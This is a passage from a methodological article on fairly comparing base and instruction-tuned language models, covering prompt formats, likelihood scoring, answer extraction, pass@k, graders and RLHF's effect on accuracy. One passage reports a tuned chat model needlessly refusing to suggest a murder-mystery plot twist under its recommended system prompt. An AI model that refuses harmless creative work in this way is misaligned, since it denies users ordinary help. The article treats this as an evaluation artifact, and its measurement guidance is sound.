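With the simple frame alone, the base model scores more than 1.5 points below the tuned one. With URIAL, the gap is 0.14. Most of that difference comes from safety, since the base model averages 4.34 over the other five aspects and the tuned one 4.36. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned counterparts, with 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2 70B.

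These small leads are better read as parity. When people compared answers to 100 of the requests, they preferred URIAL's about twice as often as the tuned models', but they called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama pairs ties. URIAL's answers also imitated the style of the models that judged them, which may have helped it.

### Does tuning mainly change style?

Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They generated answers from a tuned model with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. Across 1,000 requests to Llama-2 7B and its chat version, that token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However"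 and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The models disagreed most near the start of an answer.

They take this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which knowledge comes from pretraining and tuning mainly teaches style. The comparison supports the part about knowledge fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that the change is small, because the base model always had the tuned model's words to continue from. A 100-token answer would contain about 22 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, and generating on its own, it would diverge at the first of them. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, make the point with chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very hard.

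In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They had access to the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI does not offer to the public. Some of their nine pairs are below.

| Family | Turn 1, base with URIAL | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 2, base with URIAL | Turn 2, tuned |
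|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Base models prompted with URIAL outscored their tuned versions on the opening turn in only two of the nine pairs, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama-2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. They scored lower on the follow-up turn in all nine. From Llama-2 70B to Llama-3 70B, the tuned model's opening-turn score rose by 1.6 points, while the prompted base model's rose by 0.1. This could mean that newer tuning adds more than style, or that a fixed prompt from 2023 draws out less of what a stronger base model can do.

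Part of the weakness on follow-up questions came from the prompt, whose three examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1 8B's score on the follow-up turn rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of 7.73. With up to 50 single-turn examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 did about equally well on opening turns whether it was prompted with the examples or fine-tuned on them, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up turn.

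They also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening turns without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling at temperature 1 greatly lowered the base model's scores, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting they tried. Sampling both models at temperature 1 therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage that has little to do with its knowledge.

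Hewitt and colleagues asked how little a base model has to change to respond well to open-ended requests. They tuned Llama-2 7B on about 1,000 requests with answers, then had a language model compare this model's responses with those of each other model. All the models received their requests between user and assistant tags and decoded greedily. The untouched base model won 2.4% of its comparisons, while a version trained on the same answers without the requests won 43.3%. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompting. For Mistral 7B v0.2, three example answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete examples (6.94 against 6.99).

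Training on a single narrow task also helped. A model tuned only on poems won 22.9%, and one tuned on school mathematics problems won 23.7%, usually answering other requests in ordinary prose. The exception was a model tuned on chess games, which answered nearly everything with more chess and won 2.1%.

Hewitt and colleagues even got a similar improvement without any training, by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. Each rule gives every possible next token *w* a score, and if *r(w)* is the sum of the scores, the adjusted probability is

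p(w) ∝ p_base(w) · e^(r(w)).

A score of +4 makes a token about 55 times as probable relative to a token with a score of 0. The first of the three rules steadily raises the score of the end token as the answer grows. The second penalises every token already in the answer. The third changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens. For example, it makes "I" and "We" much less likely, because the base model often used them to open a needless refusal. With all three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Without the rule about ending, it won only 10.4%, so most of the improvement depended on getting the model to stop.

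These results convincingly support a weak version of the style claim, that a base model needs very little help to start answering requests. They do not show that such help matches good tuning. The tuned model in these comparisons had learned from only about 1,000 examples, and Zhao and colleagues found large gaps for models with more extensive tuning.

Some of the base models may also have seen instruction data during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they repeated the main tests on an early 2024 OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The base model won 4.7% of comparisons, and the version trained only on answers won 43.7%. The newest base model in the experiments by Lin, Zhao, Hewitt and their colleagues is Llama 3.1, from 2024. Newer models such as Olmo 3 have instruction data in their base training, so a bare request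 may understate their abilities much less. An evaluator should therefore measure the effect of the prompt again rather than rely on these studies.

### Treating the two models equally

Equal treatment can mean giving both models the same text or giving each the prompt that suits it best. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models the same short stories, in which someone moves an object with or without another character's knowledge. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence about where that character thinks the object is, and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the old and new locations. In a separate analysis, they also gave the tuned models the task as a question. The shared text works well for this task because finishing a sentence is reasonable for either kind of model.

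No prompt format for open-ended requests suits base and tuned models equally. Even URIAL's prompt, given to both as plain text, would omit the tuned model's chat template. An evaluator who uses identical text to isolate the effect of training should therefore repeat the comparison with several texts to see whether the result holds.

Giving each model its best prompt is a fairer test of their abilities, provided both prompts get equal effort. Lin and colleagues designed the URIAL prompt for the base models and gave the tuned models their developers' recommended system prompts (standing instructions). With its recommended prompt, Llama-2-chat 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery and proposed a scavenger hunt instead. The researchers acknowledge that these system prompts may make some tuned models more cautious. A milder one might have reduced URIAL's lead.

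The data used to improve a prompt matters as much as the effort spent on it. Zhao and colleagues searched 100 candidate examples for the one that most improved URIAL's score on MT-Bench. The example they found raised Mistral 7B v0.2's MT-Bench score by half a point but lowered its win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, from 8.2% to 7.5%. For Llama-3.1 8B, the new example improved both scores. After such a search, a score is fair only on requests that weren't used in the search. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a separate set of requests for adjusting their rules, and Askell and colleagues avoided the problem by writing their prompt first.

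A base model may keep writing past the end of its answer, so evaluators need to decide how to handle this run-on text before raters see the outputs. Askell and colleagues found that prompted models often finished a sentence as asked and then wrote the person's reply, typically a line of thanks. These additions lowered the measured toxicity by more than the prompt did, so they blocked the models from generating the label that opens the person's turn. In a preference study, run-on text would more likely count against the base model, and it would also reveal to raters which model wrote the answer.

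If the study is about default behaviour, the extra text should stay, because a user would get it too. If the study is about ability, cutting the extra text is fair. A program should do the cutting, using a rule fixed in advance and applied to both models, because someone who trims answers by hand is also choosing their best parts.

| Question | Prompt | Sampling settings | End of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
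| What does each model do by default? | Bare request for the base model, chat template for the tuned one | Those a user would get | End token or length limit, with nothing cut |
| What can each model do with good prompting? | The best found for each, with equal effort, on separate requests | The best found for each on the same separate requests | A fixed stop rule suited to each prompt |
| What did the training change? | Identical text, in several versions | Identical, at several temperatures | The same rule for both |

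A published comparison on open-ended requests should state the following about its base model:

- the exact checkpoint, and whether its training data included instructions, if the developer says so;
- the complete prompt, including the examples and their layout, since "few-shot" could describe anything from three plain answers to URIAL;
- who wrote the prompt, how many versions they tried, and which requests and scores they used to choose among them;
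- the tuned model's prompt, including any system prompt, and whether it received the same effort;
- the temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and length limit for each model (Lin and colleagues give URIAL's penalty as 1.1, while Zhao and colleagues found 1.15 in its code);
- the stop rule, any cutting afterwards, and the share of outputs that reached the length limit;
- the number of turns in the test conversations and in the examples;
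- the base model's score with a bare request or a simple frame, next to its score with the best prompt.

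## Scoring both kinds of model on questions with right answers

An evaluator can score questions with right answers without raters, and so can compare two models on thousands of them inexpensively. The evaluator still has to get an answer from each model, and most ways of doing that suit one kind of model better than the other. With a bad combination of prompt and scoring method, a model capable of answering most of the questions correctly can score no better than chance.

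### One question in three formats

Suppose a test asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, with these options:

- A. It is colder
- B. It conducts heat away from the hand faster
- C. It weighs more
- D. It reflects more light

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three formats for presenting multiple-choice questions to a model under likelihood scoring.

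| Format | What the model receives | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question, then "Answer:" | The full text of each option |
| Lettered | The question, the four options with their letters, then "Answer:" | The letters A, B, C and D |
| Hybrid | The question, the four options without letters, then "Answer:" | The full text of each option |

In every format, an option's score is its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. If *x* is the prompt and the option *a* consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, then

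ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

In this example, the numbers are invented and each word counts as one token. In the cloze format, a base model gives the three words of "It is colder" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the whole option has a probability of 0.02. The eight words of the right answer get 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. These are higher on average, but their product is only about 0.0013.

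| Option | Cloze, whole option | Cloze, per token | Lettered | Hybrid, whole option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0200 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.0013 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.0030 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.0003 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Model's answer | A | B | B | B |

The same model gets the question wrong in the cloze format and right in the lettered one. The cloze format favours short options because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Length should matter less in the hybrid format because the options are in the prompt, so once the model has started one, it can copy the rest with high probability.

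Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing ℓ(a) by the option's length. Dividing by the number of tokens *n* is equivalent to taking the *n*th root of the option's probability, which gives the "per token" column and changes the answer to B. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), GPT-3's developers used this correction in 2020. Evaluators use different units of length. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) divides by tokens, Qian and colleagues by characters, and *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, by bytes. Characters and bytes do not depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which matters when comparing models from different families but rarely within a matched pair.

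An option can also score well because it is a common phrase. "It is colder" would be a plausible reply to many questions. A second correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the log-likelihood that the option has without the question:

PMI(a) = ℓ(a | question) − ℓ(a | no question).

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists an empty text and "Answer:" alone as possible replacements for the question. If "It is colder" has a probability of 0.0004 after "Answer:" alone, the question made it 50 times as probable. If the right answer, B, has a probability of one in a million after the same text, the question made it about 1,300 times as probable, so B gets the higher score.

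The lettered format needs neither correction, and it takes one model run per question, while the cloze format takes one per option. But the model has to match its answer to a letter. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, calls this format unnatural for a model that predicts the next token. Small base models often cannot use it, so a lettered test comparing a small base model with its tuned version may mostly measure whether tuning taught the format.

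### Preferences for particular letters

Models also tend to favour some answer letters regardless of the question. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Small changes to the test, including a switch from lettered to cloze scoring, moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. Lettered scoring generally gave the highest accuracy but also the strongest letter preferences.

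In one experiment, the right answer had the same letter in every question. The scores for two matched pairs, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 52.1 | 35.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 | 44.1 |
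| Llama-2 13B, tuned | 53.1 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 71.8 | 42.6 |

Tuning shifted the 7-billion-parameter model's bias from answer letter A to B. The base model therefore leads by 36 points when every right answer is A, and the tuned model leads by 39 when every right answer is B. Swings that large make the tuned model's lead of under 5 points in the original answer order hard to interpret. The 13-billion-parameter base and tuned models are both biased towards C, so this problem affects their comparison much less.

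Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise because it reduced letter preferences while still showing the model all the options, though they note that it does not make rankings fully stable. Another check takes little enough compute to run every time. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) scores each lettered question once with the options in their published order and once in reverse.

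### Letter scoring behind a chat template

Letter scoring can fail completely if the evaluator looks for the letter in the wrong place. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) scored one tuned model, Qwen3-14B, in four ways on the same 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Prompt | Scoring | Solved examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Written answer | 0 | 77.2% |
| Chat template | Written answer | 5 | 75.2% |
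| Plain text | Likelihood of the options | 5 | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Letter probabilities at the first position | not stated | 21.1% |

With 1,000 questions, each of the three high scores has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so they are practically the same. The fourth is below the 25% that a model would get by guessing.

The likely cause is how the prompt ends. A plain prompt ends in "Answer:", and after five solved examples the natural next token is a letter. With a chat template, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a tuned model may start its reply with "The" or with a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. Nearly all the probability goes to those tokens. The answer letters get very little, perhaps 0.0004 for A and 0.0003 for B, but the scoring program still picks the most probable letter. That choice has little to do with the answer the model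 would have reached a few words later.

Verma attributes the 21.1% to this mismatch between the template and the scored position. The gap between written answers and letter scoring was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, and Verma did not establish why it varied. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for it with a fixed number. The mismatch is easy to introduce when comparing a tuned model with a base model, because letter scoring works with the base model's plain prompt and the evaluator may just add the chat template for the tuned one. The tuned model would then appear to have suffered a severe loss of knowledge.

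Large gaps also occur in the other direction. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited cybersecurity tests on ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one test, the scoring method reversed the order of two models. Gemma-4-31B scored 86.6% under likelihood scoring and 45.7% when a program searched its written answers, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Such large gaps were unusual, and the median difference was 2.8 points among the eight models whose scores changed with the method.

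Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar exception in an earlier study of irony, metaphor and other indirect language, *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. Letter scoring worked best for three of their four models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote freely, and even scoring the full text of the options beat scoring the letters. They suggest that RLHF may have made this model's probabilities a poorer guide to its answers, but they did not test this.

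### Finding the answer in written text

In generative scoring, a program has to extract the answer from the model's text. Asked about the spoon, a tuned model might write that A is wrong because both spoons are at the same temperature, and that the answer is B. A base model that has seen solved examples might write "B", then make up another question and answer it with "C". A rule that takes the first letter marks the tuned model wrong and the base model right, while one that takes the last letter does the reverse.

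Verma measured how much the rule for extracting answers can change scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,319 test problems once, and Verma applied three extraction rules to the saved text. Taking the last number gave 90.4%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The test did not include a base model, and the last-number rule would presumably do worse on one that goes on to invent further problems.

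Scores also depend on when generation stops. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K, and 59% of its answers reached the limit. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.2%. A limit that is long enough for a base model imitating one-line examples can cut off a tuned model mid-explanation. Stop rules can also cut answers short. Berriche and colleagues found a cybersecurity test that ended every answer at the first line break, which is reasonable for a model that answers on one line. Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so the test recorded empty answers. Its score rose by 85.9 points once the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer.

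Some answers can't be read under any parsing rule, and evaluators have to decide whether to leave them out or count them as wrong. In one task with 1,000 questions, Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the program could parse, both correct. The test's own scoring code left out the other 998 and reported 100%, but counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Base models follow formatting requests less reliably, so leaving out unreadable answers will often inflate their scores. Counting those answers as wrong means the score also measures how well a model follows the format. Either way, evaluators should report the share of unreadable answers for each model.

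Some evaluators avoid these difficulties by using a different method for each kind of model. *Global PIQA*, for example, uses cloze scoring for base models and written answers for tuned ones. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Choosing a set-up for base models

Qian and colleagues looked for evaluation set-ups that give reliable results for base models. They tested 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. The models differ only in their training text. Developers use small models like these to decide which text to train a large one on, so a misleading ranking can be expensive.

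Two plausible set-ups gave nearly opposite rankings of the six Norwegian models. Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, was −0.6, so if there were no ties, 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first under one set-up and last under the other.

The set-up that favoured MADLAD-400 used the cloze format and counted correct answers. The one that put it last used the lettered format and averaged the probability of the correct answer. They also differed in length normalisation and in two steps for combining the tasks into one score, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the format alone. Each set-up also included a choice that the researchers found poor for models of this size, so neither ranking is very reliable.

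They judged a set-up by whether scores rose steadily during training, whether the best final score was clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of models stayed stable from one checkpoint to the next. They then compared set-ups that differed in a single choice. The table gives the share of these comparisons that each choice won, for the small models and for three larger ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

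| Choice | 2B models | 7–9B models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| Averaging the probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Counting correct answers | 6% | 37% |
| A single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

Qian and colleagues recommend using several prompt wordings and five solved examples for models of every size. They recommend the cloze format for small models and say the lettered and hybrid formats become more useful as models grow. Their advice on format is based only on Finnish and Norwegian tasks, and they call the differences by size suggestive because they had just three larger models.

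Separate evidence supports varying the prompt. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five solved examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This result covers only one model and one set of examples, but a comparison that uses one fixed prompt cannot rule out such an effect.

Qian and colleagues tested no tuned models, and they wanted a steady signal during pretraining, which is a different aim from comparing models fairly across tuning. Their best measure, the probability of the correct answer, looks especially risky for that comparison because it could fall after tuning just because the tuned model phrases its answers differently. Counting correct answers is cruder, but it depends only on which option scores highest.

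### Does tuning add knowledge or help the model express it?

If tuning taught a model new facts, the model should assign higher probability to true statements relative to false ones, even when it isn't asked a question. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, using 45 base and 50 tuned models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, and about 89,000 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets.

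They had a language model turn every option into a plain statement. The spoon question would become four sentences of the form "A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one because it …". A model under test received each sentence separately, without a question or instructions. Its choice was the sentence with the lowest perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where x₁ to x_N are the sentence's tokens. The sentence with the lowest perplexity has the highest average probability per token, in the same sense as the "per token" column for the spoon question. In a second test, the models received the question with its lettered options and an instruction to reply with the letter only. Tuned models got a direct question inside their chat template where they had one, and base models got an unfinished sentence to complete.

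Accuracy at ranking plain statements rose slowly with model size, and base and tuned models followed roughly the same curve. Accuracy on prompted answers rose steeply. Small models often did worse when prompted than when ranking statements, while large models did much better. Prompted accuracy overtook ranking accuracy at a considerably smaller model size for tuned models than for base models.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves the link between the probabilities a model assigns and the answers it gives, and changes those probabilities much less. This agrees with Laubrock's results from classifiers applied to the models' activations.

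These results are only modest evidence that tuning adds no knowledge, because ranking statements is not a sensitive test of knowledge. Large models know far more than small ones, yet their accuracy on statements was only moderately higher, so the test could easily miss facts added by tuning. A model's best and second-best statements also usually had almost the same perplexity, so small differences in wording may decide many of the choices. In the prompted test, the base models were given no solved examples, which may explain part of their deficit. The results are still good evidence that tuning greatly improves answers to multiple-choice questions asked without solved examples.

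In a control experiment, the researchers computed the likelihood that 51 of the models assigned to each option after seeing the question and the full list of options. Accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as it did for prompted answers, and the slopes did not differ significantly. Scoring likelihoods instead of written answers therefore does not by itself separate knowledge from skill at answering, because the model still has to use the question and the list.

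### Twenty attempts at each problem

An evaluator can also let a model try a problem several times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model produces *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* answers contains no correct one. The evaluator averages the result over all problems. When *n* and *k* are both 20, a problem simply counts as solved if any of the 20 answers is right.

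Pass@k rewards varied answers. A model that has a 10% chance of being right on each independent attempt has a pass@20 of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it instead repeated its first answer 20 times, its pass@20 would be 10%.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight pairs of models using pass@20. Its GSM8K results seem at first to show that tuning does a lot of harm.

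| Pair | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
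| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without solved examples, the base model scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, often by about 30 points. With eight examples, each kind of model leads in four pairs, and the three largest base models keep a small advantage.

However, the researchers sampled answers differently from the two kinds of model. For base models, they started one answer from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. For tuned models, they drew 20 random samples at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, a token that was twice as probable as its rival becomes about a million times as probable, so most of the 20 answers were probably near-copies of one another. This probably gave the tuned models little more than one real attempt, compared with nearly 20 for the base models. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge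 that they left sampling both kinds of model in the same way for future work.

The answer formats also differed. Tuned models had to put their working and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted the first final answer from their text. Something in this arrangement seems to have lowered the tuned models' scores. In the zero-shot test, the tuned Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, which is not a believable measure of their skill at school mathematics. Munjal and colleagues report 67.0% for the tuned Qwen3-14B with 20 zero-shot attempts, but 97.4% with eight examples. Verma recorded 94.3% on GSM8K for the same model with a single greedy answer per problem. The zero-shot results are fair evidence that a base model's 20 varied attempts usually include a correct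 one, but poor evidence that tuning damaged the models' mathematics.

Math-500 is a set of 500 harder problems. The results on it depend heavily on the grader, the program that checks whether an answer matches the reference answer. Munjal and colleagues used two graders.

| Pair | Base, standard grader | Tuned, standard grader | Base, Math-Verify | Tuned, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | 33.6 | 64.2 |
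| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

Under the second grader, the base model's lead falls from 10.8 points to 0.8 for Qwen3 14B, and a 12.4-point lead disappears for Qwen3 8B. The tuned Llama 3 3B keeps its large advantage under both graders, which makes that difference the most credible in the table. Neither grader is simply better. When the researchers checked examples by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different typesetting command for it, and that both graders had rejected a plain "C" because the reference answer put the letter in brackets.

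The paper's third main result, on a set of medical calculations called MedCalc, is not reliable enough to use until someone repeats it. In the zero-shot test, the base models lead in six of the eight pairs. But the rows for two unrelated base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, with overall scores of 61.9% and 62.1%. The zero-shot row for the base version of Qwen3 8B also reappears in full as the one-example row for Qwen3 0.6B. These are probably copying mistakes, and a reader cannot tell which rows are right.

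Even the rows without visible errors may partly reflect guessing. The base Qwen3 0.6B solved 93% of the diagnosis items and 66% of the risk items, but only 5% of those that ask for a date. Diagnosis and risk items mostly ask for a clinical score, a small whole number that 20 varied attempts will often hit by luck, while a date is much harder to guess.

### A procedure for a matched pair

1. Choose the questions, the solved examples and several prompt wordings before looking at any results, and use the same ones for both models.
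2. Run both models in a shared format, with plain text and five solved examples. Score the options in the cloze format and in either the lettered or the hybrid one. State the normalisation, and repeat any lettered test with the options reversed.
3. Run each model in its native format. The base model gets solved examples and a stop rule. The tuned model gets its chat template and enough tokens to finish its answer.
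4. Read a few dozen outputs from each model before the full run. Check that the answer appears where the program looks for it and that few outputs reach the length limit.
5. Save all the written answers and apply two graders to both models' answers. Count unreadable answers as wrong and report how many there were. Where the graders disagree, check a sample by hand.
6. If the models get several attempts, use the same number and the same sampling method for both, and report pass@1 next to pass@k.
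7. Report every combination of model, format and grader, including those that contradict the main result.

The pattern across formats then limits what the evaluator can claim about the pair.

| Shared format | Native formats | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Tuned model ahead | Tuning improved how the model gives its answers |
| Tuned model ahead in cloze and lettered scoring | Tuned model ahead | Tuning may have added knowledge or skill |
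| Tuned model ahead in lettered scoring only | Tuned model ahead | Tuning taught the multiple-choice format |
| Base model ahead | Level | Plain text puts the tuned model at a disadvantage |
| Base model ahead | Base model ahead under both graders | Tuning may have cost the model some ability |
| Any | The order changes with the grader | The test cannot separate the two models |

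## Measuring what tuning costs

Raters in a preference study see one answer from each model and choose the better one. They cannot see that a model gives almost the same answer to everyone who asks, or that it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, because these properties only appear across many answers. They can also miss knowledge the model lost in tuning if the answer reads well. Evaluators need separate tests to find these problems.

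### Accuracy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known figures for a large model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI laid out the exam prompt as an answer key with worked explanations, a format that suits a base model well.

Some exam scores rose or fell sharply after tuning, which the average doesn't show. The tuned model did better on 13 of the exams and worse on 15. The table shows some of the largest changes and the longest exam.

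| Exam | Questions | Base | Tuned | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| AMC 12 (competition mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

It is tempting to conclude that RLHF improved GPT-4's chemistry and damaged its economics, but the exams are too short to support this. If two models each have a probability *p* of answering any question correctly, and they answer *n* questions independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

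√(2p(1 − p) / n).

One standard deviation is about 11 points for GRE Quantitative and about 6 for SAT Math, and both swings are smaller than that. Across all 28 exams, the typical swing was 6.6 points, and the formula predicts 7.9 from chance alone. The actual chance variation is probably smaller than 7.9, because both models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. An evaluator who has the individual answers should therefore count the questions that only one of the models got right.

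The medical exam is the most likely to show a real loss, because its score fell by 3.2 points, or 1.7 standard deviations. But one or two falls that large would be unsurprising among 28 comparisons. The exam also counts no more towards the average than the 25-question AMC 12. When each question counts equally instead, the tuned model got 7 fewer right out of 3,338, which is still practically no change.

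OpenAI did not make the same comparison for free-response questions. It had given GPT-4 most of these questions as plain requests, which it acknowledged probably favours a model that can follow instructions. A low essay score for the base model would have been hard to interpret for the same reason as GPT-3's failure to write the frog story.

Tuning can lower the average accuracy of small models even when it leaves a large model's average unchanged. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models of several sizes and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC (science questions) and TriviaQA. The small models lost accuracy. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average when the prompts contained no solved examples and left it about the same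 when they did. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve.

A gain that disappears when the prompt includes examples suggests that RLHF mostly taught the larger models how to respond to a question. Bai and colleagues got this result without the pretraining updates that OpenAI had used to limit InstructGPT's losses. They suggest that larger models forget less during further training, and they warn that studying only small models could mislead people about large ones.

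Multiple-choice tests may also miss losses in specialist knowledge. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, took sentences from research papers in four fields and cut each off just before a technical term. In one prompt about neural networks, "learning through gradient descent using the" should be followed by "backpropagation". They recorded where the right word ranked among the model's predictions. Tuning often changes how sharply a model concentrates its probability, but the rank does not depend on this.

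Sharma and colleagues tested six matched pairs with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the base models generally did better. Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 got worse after tuning in all four fields, while Qwen2 1.5B and Llama-3.1 8B declined less and occasionally improved. The test uses identical text for both models and needs no solved examples, but it favors base models because they are trained to continue text such as a sentence from a paper. Tuning could lower a technical term's ranking just by making conversational words more likely. They acknowledge that this could affect their results. The test is therefore better for finding fields worth checking with direct questions than for proving that a model has forgotten something.

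### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

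ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total.

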